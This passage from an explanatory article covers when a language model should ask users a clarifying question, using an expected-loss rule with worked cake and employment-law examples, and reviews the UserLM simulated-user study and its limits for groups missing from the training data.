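This method can also miss readings that the annotators did not think of. The different readings came from the people who had answered the Google questions, up to five people per question in the main dataset. If all five thought of American football, asking would satisfy no more of them than answering, and the method favors the direct answer in a tie. The model would then learn not to ask the question that a user in Lagos needs. Zhang, Knox and Choi partly addressed this by also collecting readings from a language model's varied answers,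 which can include some that the annotators missed.

### When a question is worth its cost

The tie-breaking rule treats a question as almost free. If asking raised the share of satisfied users from 90% to 91%, the training data would favour it, though 90 people in 100 would have answered a question they didn't need. Let ℓ(a, i) be the loss when the model gives answer a to someone with intent i, c the cost of asking and R the expected loss that remains after the user replies. The model should ask if

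minₐ Σᵢ p(i | x) ℓ(a, i) > c + R

The left side is the expected loss from the best guess. A question is therefore worth asking only if it prevents more harm than it causes through delay and annoyance.

Suppose asking the user a question carries a loss of 1, a spoiled cake a loss of 5, and acting on the wrong country's employment law a loss of 100. The model assigns a 5% chance to its best guess being wrong. For the cake, guessing has an expected loss of 0.25, which is less than the loss from asking, so the model should answer. For the employment question, guessing has an expected loss of 5. If one user in five gives an unhelpful reply and the model has to guess anyway, those guesses add an expected loss of 1 to the loss from asking. The total is 2, which is still less than 5, so the model should ask.

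The rule relies on the model's probabilities, so a model with confident but mistaken defaults will follow it correctly and still not ask when a question would help most. In the football example, suppose explaining the wrong game carries a loss of 1, asking carries a loss of 0.15, and there is no further loss after the user replies. A model that gives American football a probability of 0.913 has an expected loss of 0.087 from guessing, so it guesses American football, which is wrong for 90% of the users in the example. With the users' prior, its expected loss from guessing would be 0.33, and it would ask.

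Stating an assumption often takes users less effort than answering a question. "For a sponge cake in an oven without a fan, 180°C" requires nothing more from users who are baking a sponge cake, and the others can correct it. Suppose the assumption is wrong for 30% of users, 80% of those notice, and correcting it is a loss of 1 unit, the same as answering a question. If missing the error is a loss of 5 units for the cake, the expected loss is 0.3 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5), or 0.54, which is less than the loss from asking everyone. For employment law, where missing it is a loss of 100 units, the expected loss is 0.3 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 100), or 6.24, because a few people will overlook the assumption and act on the wrong law. A model should therefore ask which country someone is in before explaining their right to notice, but it can usually state that it is assuming a sponge cake.

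### Simulated users trained on real ones

Tests of any remedy are more useful if the simulated users behave like real ones. Naous and colleagues trained a language model, UserLM, to write the user's side of a conversation. They used GPT-4o to summarise, in general terms, the user's goal in each of 343,951 English conversations from WildChat. They then trained UserLM to write the user's next message from that goal and the conversation so far, and to end the conversation where the user had.

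UserLM's messages were far more natural than those of GPT-4o playing a user. A program that detects machine-written text gave its opening messages an average score of 80 out of 100 for seeming human, compared with 90 for real users' messages and 3 for GPT-4o's. UserLM also varied its wording about as much as people do and revealed details more gradually.

The researchers then had GPT-4o help simulated users with 65 mathematics and programming tasks. It scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic, but it may partly reflect UserLM's own mistakes. UserLM passed on only about 76% of the information in the task, compared with 84.7% for GPT-4o in the same role. It also added demands of its own in 43.8% of cases, such as a ban on certain built-in functions. Real people leave things out and add demands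 too, but the researchers did not have people attempt the same tasks, so nobody knows which score is closer to what GPT-4o would achieve with real users.

UserLM can't be relied on to represent groups missing from its data. WildChat's visitors came from 192 countries, but the researchers used only their English conversations, so someone who wrote only in Yoruba had no influence on the model. UserLM did predict messages much better than other models when tested on people whose conversations were not in its training data, including PRISM's English-speaking participants. Naous and colleagues note that non-native speakers in the Middle East often phrase requests differently from Americans, and they leave simulators of particular groups to future work.

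They suggest that UserLM could be a starting point for such simulators, reducing the data needed from each group. A developer would still have to check the simulator against real members of the group on the same tasks, as Seshadri and colleagues did for speakers of AAVE and Indian English. Without that check, a high score with simulated Kenyan users would mainly show that the assistant works well with the simulator.
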